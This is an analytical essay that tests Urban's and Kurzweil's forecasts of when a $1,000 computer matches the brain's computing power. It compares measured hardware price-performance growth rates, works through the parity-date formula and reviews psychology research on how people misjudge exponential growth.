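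For 2015, the answer depends even more on the kind of hardware. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated that cheap hardware in 2017 performed 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 for $1,000. Urban's milestone of 10^13 for $1,000 is near the top of this range. However, the estimate is for two years after the milestone, and the series implies 4 × 10^13 by then, slightly above the range. In 2015, AI Impacts priced a machine with 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at about $100,000, or 3 × 10^11 for $1,000, about a thirtieth of the milestone.

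Urban's figure for 2015 is therefore plausible for very good buys at peak speed, but too high for hardware at AI Impacts' price. The series fits best when it starts with a shared minicomputer and ends with an exceptional bargain, and this change in the kind of machine adds to its growth. From the Sun-3 to Kurzweil's 2004 computer, price-performance rose ten-thousandfold in about 20 years, or a hundredfold per decade, doubling every 18 months.

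### Measured growth rates

Urban's series requires a doubling every year. The reviewer of Kurzweil's 2024 book fitted a line to its chart and found 52 doublings in 80 years, or one every 18.4 months. At that rate, price-performance rises about 92-fold in ten years, less than a tenth of the rise in Urban's series.

The computers Kurzweil used improved at a similar rate. As a student in 1967, he used a multimillion-dollar IBM 7094 that ran at 0.25 MIPS. His 2004 computer was 8,000 times as fast and cost about a thousandth as much, so its price-performance was eight million times better. That is 23 doublings in 37 years, or one every 19 months. Kurzweil argued that the true rate was faster, because the newer machine also had far more memory and a more powerful instruction set.

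Nordhaus provides the best support for yearly doubling. His growth rates are logarithmic, so the 74 percent a year he reports for 1985 to 1995 means multiplying by e^0.74, or about 2.1, each year. The 61 percent for the years after 1995 means multiplying by about 1.8. Together these rates give a rise of about 740,000-fold between 1985 and 2005, close to the millionfold rise in Urban's series and far more than the ten-thousandfold rise given above.

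The likely reason is that the typical machine in Nordhaus's data changed. His median cost for the 1980s was about $25 an hour for 1 MIPS, in 2006 dollars. By his formula, a $10,000 Sun-3 would have cost about $1 an hour, before adjusting for inflation and adding running costs. His typical machine of the 1980s was therefore more like a VAX than a workstation, and part of the later growth came from personal computers replacing expensive shared machines. People who switched did get much more computing for their money, but this was a one-time gain for the industry.

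Growth slowed after about 2005. Until then, engineers could fit more transistors into the same area without increasing its power use. Once they no longer could, heat kept them from raising clock speeds much further. Coyle and Hampton found slower improvement in ordinary processors after 2005 and again after 2015. Their percentages are also logarithms, but to base 10, so their 14.2 percent a year for graphics chips before 2015 equals an ordinary growth rate of about 39 percent a year.

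| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban's series | 1985–2025 | 1 year | 1,000 times |
| Computers, Nordhaus | 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1,700 times |
| Computers, Nordhaus | 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 440 times |
| Kurzweil's 2024 chart, reviewer's fit | 80 years | 1.5 years | 92 times |
| Ordinary processors, Coyle and Hampton | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 8 times |
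| Ordinary processors, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 21 years | 1.4 times |
| Graphics chips, Coyle and Hampton | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years | 27 times |
| Graphics chips, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years | 7 times |
| AI chips, Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 54 times |

The type of chip explains much of the difference in recent rates. Graphics chips perform many simple calculations at once, so adding circuits helps them even when each circuit barely gets faster. The ordinary programs in SPEC's benchmarks benefit less from added circuits. Coyle and Hampton also suggest that prices were kept up by demand for machines with good floating-point performance, partly for AI, and by supply problems during the pandemic. Slower growth in price-performance can therefore reflect the market as well as the technology.

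Even for graphics chips, the doubling time depends on which ones a study includes. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found slower growth for the top graphics chips, with a doubling time of 2.95 years.

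Lower precision can make growth in computing power look faster. According to Epoch AI, the raw number of operations per second on graphics chips has risen about 20 percent a year, and tensor cores and shorter numbers have provided further gains. Moving to 16-bit tensor cores makes a chip about ten times as fast, a gain that would take five years on Kurzweil's 2024 trend. Developers can gain more speed by moving to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but they can't keep reducing the number of bits indefinitely.

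Epoch AI's latest rate, 49 percent a year, is faster than most of these earlier figures for graphics chips and close to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate. According to AI Impacts, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 49 percent.

That rate comes from only twelve quarters of sales, and its statistical range is 36 to 66 percent a year. Price-performance grew 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. So AI chips improved at the pace Urban's series requires, but only for about a year and a half. The average over a longer period is almost the same as over the full three years. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch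 in 2016, a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

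## Linear, geometric and accelerating readings of the milestones

Urban's milestones form a geometric progression, in which each fraction is a thousand times the one before. Adding the same amount each year from 2015 puts human level about 10,000 years away, while continuing the thousandfold steps puts it in 2025. On Kurzweil's curve, where the growth rate itself rises, a $1,000 computer reaches human level in 2023.

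| Year | Linear | Geometric | Kurzweil's accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 0.15% | 3.2% | 11% |
| 2022 | 0.17% | 13% | 50% |
| 2023 | 0.18% | 25% | 108% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 100% | 500% |

The percentages are shares of a brain that performs 10^16 calculations per second.

### Adding the same amount each year

A $1,000 computer had 0.0001 percent of human-level computing power in 2005 and 0.1 percent in 2015. That is a gain of 0.0999 percentage points in ten years, or 0.00999 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 99.9 points would take 10,000 years.

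A linear forecast depends on the period used to measure the pace. In the essay, which Gizmodo republished, Urban describes two kinds of linear forecast. Most people judge the next 30 years by the previous 30, while cleverer forecasters use the current rate, which is more accurate "but still way off". At the average pace since 1985, the milestones imply a wait of about 30,000 years. If the computer's power doubled in the last year, that year's gain implies about 2,000. A linear forecast of a quantity that keeps doubling therefore gets shorter every time somebody updates it, which is a sign that the method is wrong.

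Kurzweil's example of this mistake is the human genome. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes his account of biochemists in 1990 who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and expected the rest to take a century or longer. At a constant pace, the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years, the same figure as the linear reading of the milestones gives. If the amount transcribed had doubled every year, they would have finished in the fourteenth year, and the project finished in 2003. The first year's pace was a very poor guide to the finish date, though the match doesn't prove that output doubled every year.

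### Multiplying by the same factor

Kurzweil calculates the yearly growth factor, G, from the computing power that $1,000 buys in two different years:

G = 10^((log of later power − log of earlier power) ÷ number of years)

Urban's figures rise from 10^10 in 2005 to 10^13 in 2015, so the annual growth factor G is 10^(3/10), or about 1.995. At that rate, another thousandfold increase takes ten years.

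Most of the increase comes at the end. In 2020, halfway through the last decade, the computer should be at only 3.2 percent of human level. It reaches 50 percent in 2024, so half the total is added in the final year. On a bar chart ten centimetres tall, the 2015 bar would be a tenth of a millimetre high, the 2020 bar about three millimetres and the 2024 bar five centimetres.

A low percentage in 2020 was therefore not evidence against the forecast. The forecast was better tested by checking whether computing power per dollar had risen about 32-fold since 2015, as the series implied.

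### Kurzweil's double exponential

Urban's series grows at a constant rate, but the curve behind it does not. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil fits this formula to twentieth-century machines, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The fraction 20.40/6.00 is 3.4. In 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power of zero, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11 = −5. By 2000 the 6 has grown to 20.4, so the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4. In ordinary exponential growth the exponent rises by the same amount each year, but here it grows exponentially, which is why Kurzweil calls the curve a double exponential. The curve's doubling time is about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

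The calculation for 2015 goes as follows:

- (2015 − 1900) ÷ 100 = 1.15
- 3.4^1.15 = 4.085
- 6 × 4.085 − 11 = 13.5, so S = 10^13.5

| Year | Implied by Urban's series | Kurzweil's formula | Formula's fraction of 10^16 | Formula's growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10^4 | 10^6.0 | A ten-billionth | – |
| 1995 | 10^7 | 10^8.2 | 1/65,000,000 | 160 times |
| 2005 | 10^10 | 10^10.7 | 1/200,000 | 310 times |
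| 2015 | 10^13 | 10^13.5 | 1/310 | 670 times |
| 2025 | 10^16 | 10^16.7 | 5 | 1,550 times |

On Kurzweil's curve, the $1,000 computer of 1985 was at a ten-billionth of human level, a hundred times higher than Urban's figure of a trillionth. The gap narrows to a factor of three by 2015. Urban's series is straighter than the curve it accompanies because it applies a doubling time of one year to all four decades, while the formula reaches that pace only in 2015.

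Kurzweil's formula gives ten times too much computing power per $1,000 for the Sun-3 workstation of 1985, an error as large as that of Urban's series but in the opposite direction. For 2004 the formula gives 2.7 × 10^10, more than 25 times what Kurzweil's own computer of that year provided per $1,000. A computer that was better value would have come closer, but the curve was already well above an ordinary personal computer when he published it.

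The acceleration matters more in longer forecasts. Kurzweil expected that around 2049, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for ten billion human brains. Extending Urban's constant doubling beyond 2025 gives a date of about 2058.

### Why Kurzweil expected growth to accelerate

Kurzweil's argument begins with ordinary exponential growth. He assumes that computing power for a given cost, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He also assumes that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. With c1 and c2 as constants and t as time:

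- V = c1 × W
- dW/dt = c2 × V = c1 × c2 × W
- W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t)

Here dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, W0 is its starting level and e is about 2.718. Because knowledge grows in proportion to its current level, its doubling time is constant, as in Urban's series.

Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, which also grow exponentially:

- N = c3 × e^(c4 × t)
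- dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1 × c2 × c3 × e^(c4 × t) × W
- W = W0 × exp((c1 × c2 × c3 ÷ c4) × e^(c4 × t))

The last line has an exponential inside another exponential. More knowledge makes better computers, which add to knowledge, and a growing budget keeps speeding up this cycle.

For the derived curve to match the fitted formula, c4 must be about 0.012, which means that resources grow by only 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that growth rate, they would have been roughly $280 billion a year in 1900, decades before the first electronic computers, so spending on computing must have grown far faster. The derivation can still be partly right if extra money brings steeply diminishing returns, but Kurzweil's equations assume that doubling the money doubles the rate of learning.

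He also considered other equations. If knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, for instance, it becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil rejected this because resources appear finite, and preferred a version in which knowledge gains value as a network does:

dW/dt = W + W × ln W

This also leads to a double exponential. Kurzweil gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), although the exact solution is smaller by a constant factor. These equations describe similar feedback but have very different consequences, and he chose between them partly by checking which one matched past trends. The derivation therefore adds little independent support for extending those trends.

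*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since Kurzweil's book, provides some outside evidence of acceleration. It cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that humanity's total computing capacity rose 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The doubling time therefore fell from about 1.3 years to one year. But total capacity also rises when people buy more computers, so these figures can't show that computing power per dollar grew at an accelerating rate. Measured price-performance improved more slowly after about 2005.

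Acceleration in computing does not imply acceleration everywhere. Urban held that the world advanced faster from 1985 to 2015 than in the 30 years before. Muehlhauser replied that this might be true of information technology but false of most other fields, such as energy and transport. Figures in *Halfway to the Singularity* support his doubt, showing that American productivity rose 112 percent from 1950 to 1984 and 73 percent from 1985 to 2019.

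### How people underestimate exponential growth

Psychologists have tested the mistake that Urban and Kurzweil warn about. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes the model that fitted their answers. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it with a factor of about:

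α × e^(β × b)

Here α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2, so people did multiply but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent.

With α at 1 and β at 0.2, this would turn the milestones' factor of 1,000 per decade into 1,000^0.2, or about four. A reader who made that error in 2015 would expect the computer to reach 0.4 percent of human level by 2025 and 100 percent only in 2065. This is an illustration, since nobody ran the experiment with Urban's numbers. The value of β also deserves caution. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) reviewed a seminal and increasingly cited study in this field and called it "seriously flawed".

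Later experiments found similar errors in other settings. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated their balance at retirement. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. The average guesses were almost linear. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated growth over the period by 45.7 percent.

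People extrapolate linear trends much better than exponential ones. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. Participants' forecasts of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased, but they underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. Charts of computer prices are noisy too, since machines sold in the same year can differ widely in value.

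How a series is presented also matters. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, and about a quarter of participants got the answer right with decreasing series of numbers. Urban's milestones are easy to restate as a decreasing series. Matching one brain took a trillion $1,000 computers in 1985, then a billion, a million and a thousand, and the next number in the series is one. Urban's wording, with its trillionths and billionths, is already close to this form, which may be why the pattern is so easy to see.

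A logarithmic chart can also help. Its vertical axis gives each factor of ten the same height, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, which people can extend by eye. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. The charts had either a linear or a logarithmic axis, which ended at 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

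At average growth rates of 31 and 34 percent a day, people underestimated less with logarithmic charts, and at 31 percent they were close to the right answer. At higher rates, they did worst with linear charts whose axis ran to 10,000, where early growth looked almost flat. The other kinds of chart gave mostly similar results. A linear chart of Urban's series that runs up to human level has the same problem, because everything before 2015 lies almost along the bottom.

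The volunteers had seen an explanation of logarithmic scales beforehand, and growth in the imaginary epidemics slowed over time. Hutzler and colleagues noted that this slowing made the task easier for people who tend to underestimate. That tendency would also be less of a handicap with real computers if their progress slowed.

### How a logarithmic chart can mislead

A logarithmic chart corrects for linear thinking but can hide large errors. Kurzweil's formula rises from 10^-5 in 1900 to 10^16 in 2023, a range of 21 orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic chart 21 centimetres tall, each centimetre represents a factor of ten. A computer that provides 10^14 calculations per second in 2023 is only two centimetres below the forecast, which a casual reader might consider close. On a linear chart of the same height, the forecast is at the top and the computer is two millimetres above the bottom.

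*Halfway to the Singularity* compares Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 with data he published a year later and finds that computing power fell short by a factor of about 100. If price is proportional to computing power, a machine that was forecast to cost $1,000 actually cost about $100,000.

Changes in growth rate are just as easy to miss. On a logarithmic chart where each centimetre is a factor of ten, doubling every year raises the line by about three centimetres in a decade, and doubling every 18 months raises it by about two. The two lines look similar, but after ten years the faster one represents about ten times as much computing power.

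Hutzler and colleagues acknowledge a version of this trade-off, arguing that in an epidemic, noticing exponential growth early matters more than estimating the final number exactly. A forecast such as Urban's also requires the number, because it gives a price and a year.

Logarithmic charts are useful because they can reveal steady growth that linear charts hide. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives the example of the number of computers connected to the internet, which seems to explode suddenly around 1993 on a linear chart. A logarithmic chart shows that growth had been fairly steady for years, and somebody looking at it could have seen the boom coming. The scale shows ratios correctly, but a small gap on the page can represent a very large difference in practice.

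### A curve that levels off

A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows that past ratios were roughly equal, not that the next one will be the same. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) points out that most processes studied as exponential growth eventually run into a limit, and suggests that a logistic curve may be more appropriate for the long run. Such a curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

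Suppose the $1,000 computer could never exceed a hundredth of human level. If g is the fraction in Urban's series and L is the ceiling, a logistic curve with the same early growth is:

fraction = L × g ÷ (L + g)

With L set at 0.01, the results are:

| Year | Urban's series | Curve with a ceiling of 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 10^-12 | 10^-12 | Negligible |
| 1995 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 | Negligible |
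| 2005 | 10^-6 | 0.9999 × 10^-6 | 0.01% lower |
| 2015 | 0.001 | 0.00091 | 9% lower |
| 2020 | 0.032 | 0.0076 | 76% lower |
| 2025 | 1 | 0.0099 | 99% lower |

Nobody could have used the data available in 2015 to tell these two curves apart. The curves differed by 9 percent that year, which is less than half a millimetre on the 21-centimetre chart, while estimates of how much computing power $1,000 bought differed by a factor of a hundred. Ten years later, one curve is at human level and the other is a hundred times lower. The ceiling in this example is invented, but any ceiling well above the latest measurement would be just as hard to detect.

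Real technologies have levelled off in this way. Readers discussing *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* pointed to processor clock speeds and to aircraft, whose speed record dated from 1976. They disagreed about why aircraft stopped getting faster. One argued that engineers could probably build a faster passenger plane but there would be no market for it. A trend can end because of costs or weak demand, long before it reaches a physical limit. The reviewer accused Kurzweil of cherry-picking because his book has many charts of exponential growth but doesn't mention the technologies that broke the pattern.

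Kurzweil expected individual technologies to level off. Urban's essay explains his view that progress comes in S-curves, in which a technology improves slowly, then rapidly, then plateaus as it matures. A new technology then starts its own S-curve, and together the curves keep rising exponentially. One of the review's readers added that Kurzweil never claimed exponentials last forever, only that many last longer than current technology would allow. The reader argued that even if a technology can improve only another hundredfold, knowing that its growth is exponential gives a very different picture of the next few decades.

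This is a good reply to anyone who treats the limits of one kind of chip as the limits of computing. But it requires the next technology to arrive on time and improve at least as fast as the last one. Graphics chips kept improving after ordinary processors slowed down, which fits Kurzweil's account, but by most measurements they improved at no more than half the pace Urban's forecast required.

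## Turning a fraction of the brain into a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a brain estimate, a budget and a steady rate of growth, one formula gives the date:

years to parity = log(brain estimate ÷ computing the budget buys now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Parity is the point at which the computer performs as many operations per second as the brain estimate. The first logarithm measures how far the computer has to go, and the second how far it gets in a year. With Urban's values for 2015:

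- 10^16 ÷ 10^13 = 1,000, and log 1,000 = 3
- Computing power doubles every year, and log 2 = 0.301
- 3 ÷ 0.301 = 9.97 years, which gives 2025

The first logarithm depends on the brain estimate, the price of computing and the budget. Changing any one of them by a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 years. For example, AI Impacts' hardware price for 2015 implies that $1,000 bought about a thirtieth of the computing power Urban gives. From that starting point, parity takes 15 years and arrives in 2030.

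The growth rate, by contrast, scales the whole wait. If computing power doubles every two years, the ten years become twenty. If it doubles only every 21 years, as Coyle and Hampton's figures for ordinary processors after 2015 imply, a thousandfold rise takes 209 years.

We can also use the formula to find the growth rate a forecast implies. Grace (2015) quotes Moravec in 2009 estimating that a home computer had about 10,000 MIPS and that closing the gap with the brain, which he put at 100 million MIPS, would take "only about 20 or 30 years". That ten-thousandfold rise requires growth of 58 percent a year over 20 years, or 36 percent a year over 30. Urban's series requires 100 percent a year. Epoch AI has since measured growth of 49 percent a year for AI chips, which falls between Moravec's two rates.

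### Kurzweil's claim that the brain estimate hardly matters

Kurzweil estimated that a thousandfold error in his brain estimate would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, a millionfold error by about 15 years, and a billionfold error by about 21 years. The Singularity is his name for a trillionfold expansion of human intelligence through merging with machines, which he dated to 2045.

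He explains the numbers in his endnotes. If price-performance kept doubling every year, a thousandfold rise would take ten years. But he thought the doubling time was slowly getting shorter, so he estimated eight years and expected each further thousandfold rise to take a little less time.

The table compares his figures with the delays at other growth rates.

| Growth in computing per dollar | Delay if the brain estimate is 1,000 times too low | A million times too low | A billion times too low |
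|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's published figures | 8 years | 15 years | 21 years |
| Kurzweil's formula, counting from 2023 | 9 years | 16 years | 24 years |
| Kurzweil's formula, counting from 2045 | 7 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Tenfold every 61 months | 15 years | 31 years | 46 years |
| Doubling every two and a half years | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |

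The middle rate, 61 months, comes from a reviewer's fit to the long-run trend in Kurzweil's own 2024 chart. The slowest is Epoch AI's rate for graphics chips in general. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, supports the middle rate. It rejects faster-than-exponential growth in machine intelligence and puts past growth in computing power at 60 percent a year, or a thousandfold in about 15 years.

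Kurzweil's figures follow from his premises, since they fall between the two sets of delays his formula gives. He was also right that logarithms make large errors in the brain estimate much less important. A tenfold error shifts the date by three to eight years at the steady rates in the table, which is small in a forecast covering a century.

But the delays are short only if growth keeps accelerating. At a steady rate, each further thousandfold error adds the same delay, and at the slowest rate in the table a billionfold error delays the date by 75 years instead of 21. Even an eight-year error would be serious for Urban's forecast, which named a single year only a decade away.

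The parity date depends on both the brain estimate and the rate of hardware growth. With Dettmers's brain estimate of 10^21 and Urban's $1,000 computer of 2015 as the starting point, parity comes in 2042 if computing power per dollar doubles every year, 2056 if it grows tenfold every 61 months, and 2081 if it doubles every two and a half years. Dettmers thought superhuman AI unlikely this century, but his brain estimate alone would push parity for $1,000 hardware past 2100 only if the doubling time were longer than about 3.2 years.

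Another test comes from the forecasts for whole brain emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008. They calculated when $1 million would buy enough computing for each of three levels of biological detail, once from the price trend for ordinary computers and once from the trend for supercomputers. Grace later calculated when the same computing would cost $100 an hour.

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Supercomputers, $1 million | Grace, $100 an hour |
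|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Electrical activity in detail | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2043 |
| Chemistry inside cells | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2055 |

Grace estimated that 10^13 FLOP/s cost about $1 an hour in 2015. At that rate, 10^18 FLOP/s cost $100,000 an hour, and the price had to fall by a factor of a thousand to reach $100 an hour. Grace assumed that prices fell tenfold every four years, so that drop would take 12 years.

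The brain estimate in the last row is ten million times the one in the first, and switching between them changes the date by 25 to 45 years, depending on the column. With the same brain estimate and budget, switching from the supercomputer trend to the trend for ordinary computers changes the date by 23 to 43 years. Choosing the wrong price trend can therefore shift the date about as much as a ten-millionfold error in the brain estimate.

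### Kurzweil's dates and his adjustments

Kurzweil published several dates for a $1,000 computer with the brain's computing power.

| Date | Where it appeared | Brain estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | Price trend |
| 2023 | Essay, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Formula for accelerating growth |
| 2025 | *The Singularity Is Near*, chapter 3, 2005 | 10^16 | Chart of computing per $1,000 |
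| About 2020 | The same chapter | 10^16 | Chart, with adjustments |
| 2023 | The same book's appendix | 10^16 | Formula for accelerating growth |

The essay and the appendix use the same formula. Halving the brain estimate between them moved the exact result by only about a year, from late 2023 to late 2022, so Kurzweil could give "around the year 2023" both times.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume the kind of calculation that neural networks use. He estimated that these calculations were at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor such as a Pentium, a saving he equated to about six years of progress. He did not show where this saving enters his formula, which also fits his twentieth-century machines without the adjustment.

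This could help explain why his curve was already more than 25 times above his own computer in 2004. If the curve counts a cheaper kind of calculation, it shouldn't be compared with an ordinary personal computer, and the 2023 date isn't a forecast for ordinary $1,000 computers.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil started with 2025 and gave two main reasons why the date could come sooner:

- Chips designed for one repetitive job could improve price-performance a thousandfold, cutting about eight years. Such chips already produced the moving images in video games, and he expected brain simulations to be repetitive too. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats the same basic wiring pattern billions of times.
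- At least 99 percent of the computing power on the internet was idle. Using it could improve price-performance by another factor of 100 to 1,000.

Together these amount to a factor of 100,000 to a million, or 17 to 20 years with yearly doubling. In full, they would have moved the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2008, about when the book came out. Kurzweil chose "around 2020", only five years before 2025, which corresponds to a factor of 32. He must have expected to realise only a small part of the possible gain, though he didn't say how much.

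The case for specialised chips is good, because graphics chips did go on to improve faster than ordinary processors. But Urban's figure of 10^13 for 2015 was plausible only for graphics chips that were very good buys, measured at peak speed. Taking another eight years off a forecast that starts from that figure would count much of the same improvement twice.

The argument from idle computers is weaker. A computer's rated speed is what it can do when fully busy, so the chart already counts its idle time. One owner could borrow a hundred idle machines, but if every owner tried to do the same, each would get about one machine's worth of computing.

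Kurzweil also suggested using transistors as analogue devices. A single transistor can multiply two values represented by continuous voltages, while a digital circuit needs thousands of transistors. He did not factor this into his date, and he conceded that analogue circuits take a long time to design. He separately forecast that by around 2018, $1,000 would buy 10^13 bits of memory, his estimate of how much a person knows.

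### Bostrom's dates from 1998

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation for the world's best supercomputer in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He started with the fastest machine of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower was Moravec's 10^14. For the higher, he counted 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, with each synapse carrying 100 five-bit signals a second, and gave the result as 10^17.

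| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

Multiplying Bostrom's inputs gives 2.5 × 10^17, and his later dates fit this unrounded figure. With exactly 10^17, the formula gives 2014 and 2022.

Adding six months to the doubling time delays parity by four years for the lower estimate and nine for the higher. The delay is longer for the higher estimate because an error in the growth rate accumulates over more doublings.

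Bostrom took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every 18 months, and he doubted that it had much predictive power beyond about 15 years, or around 2012. Both dates for the higher estimate fall after that. He also allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use machines as fast as the best supercomputer. In a postscript from October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing the lower estimate within the period he had forecast.

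Bostrom, in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, used a slower doubling time of two years but expected supercomputers to reach the higher estimate earlier, before 2019, so he must have started from a higher speed. IBM was then planning a machine that would perform 10^15 operations per second in 2005, and doubling that speed every two years gives 10^17 in 2018. Blue Gene/L reached only about a quarter of the planned speed in 2005, and starting from there adds about four years.

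Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers didn't matter much, because his point was that computers would almost certainly match the brain's computing power well before 2050. That claim is broad enough that an error of four or even ten years does little to weaken it.

### AI Impacts' interval of −14 to 41 years

In 2017, AI Impacts put a range into the formula for each input instead of a single value:

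- Hardware as cheap to run as a person: 4 × 10^9 to 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar
- Cheap hardware in 2017: 3 × 10^8 to 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar
- Growth in FLOP/s per dollar: 16 to 78 percent a year

To get the first range, the group divided an estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, by $2.6 million. The estimate is based on how fast the brain moves information. The $2.6 million is the cost of paying somebody $100 an hour, day and night, for three years, which is about how long a computer lasts.

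The two ends of the interval are:

- log(4 × 10^9 ÷ 3 × 10^10) ÷ log 1.16 = −14 years
- log(1.3 × 10^11 ÷ 3 × 10^8) ÷ log 1.16 = 41 years

A negative answer means that parity had already happened. Counting from 2017, the interval runs from 2003 to 2058.

Both ends of the interval use the slowest growth rate. This makes the interval as wide as possible, because slower growth moves future dates later and past dates earlier. With growth of 78 percent a year, the same prices and brain estimates give about −3.5 to 10.5 years, or roughly 2013 to 2028. Uncertainty about growth therefore makes the interval about four times as wide.

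The group warned against reading too much into the interval's width, because the interval combined several vague ranges. When the group used probability distributions instead of only the endpoints of each range, the interval narrowed to −14 to 22 years. A much wider set of brain estimates expanded it to −31 to 99 years.

AI Impacts gave the narrower set of brain estimates 60 percent of the weight and the wider set 40 percent. It estimated a 30 percent chance that parity had already happened, a 45 percent chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would happen later. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

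### Why $1,000

Moravec's argument for $1,000 was that a machine must cost less than the person it replaces. Grace tested this by converting the price into an hourly cost. For a $1,000 "brain" that works 40 hours a week for three years, the calculation is:

- 3 × 52 × 40 = 6,240 hours
- $1,000 ÷ 6,240 = $0.16 an hour

Grace pointed out that such a machine could earn at least several hundred times its cost, so much more expensive machines would already be worth buying. A machine that replaced somebody paid $50 an hour and worked the same hours would pay for itself at any price up to $312,000. If it worked day and night, the limit would be $1.3 million, close to Grace's threshold of $1 million. These limits exclude electricity, repairs and any other costs, which Grace expected to be few.

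Moravec was right about the most expensive machines. A $30 million supercomputer running continuously for three years costs more than $1,100 an hour, far more than most people earn. But it doesn't follow from his argument that the price must fall all the way to $1,000. A drop from $10 million to $1,000 is four orders of magnitude and would take 13 years at Urban's pace, and a machine would become cheaper than many workers well before the price reached $1,000.

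A better reason for choosing $1,000 is that a computer at that price could be a mass-market product. At 16 cents an hour, it would be cheaper than almost any paid worker in the world, and many households could afford one. Urban wanted to know when such computers would become affordable, so $1,000 is a sensible choice. That price is a poor choice for predicting when a company could first profit from replacing an employee, or when a laboratory could first build a machine with the brain's computing power.

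### How a larger budget moves the date

Bostrom thought predictions of when somebody would first develop superintelligence should be based on how much computing power a sum such as $100 million could buy. The table shows how the date changes with the budget, using Urban's price for 2015 and a brain estimate of 10^16.

| Budget | Operations per second in 2015 | Parity with yearly doubling | Tenfold every 61 months | Doubling every two and a half years |
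|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10^13 | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 |
| $100,000 | 10^15 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
| $1 million | 10^16 | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 |
| $100 million | 10^18 | 2008 | Before 2015 | Before 2015 |

Raising the budget from $1,000 to $100,000 makes parity arrive seven years earlier with yearly doubling and 17 years earlier at the slowest rate. The growth rate also matters less, because the larger budget starts much closer to the target. The dates from the three rates span 15 years for $1,000 but only five years for $100,000.

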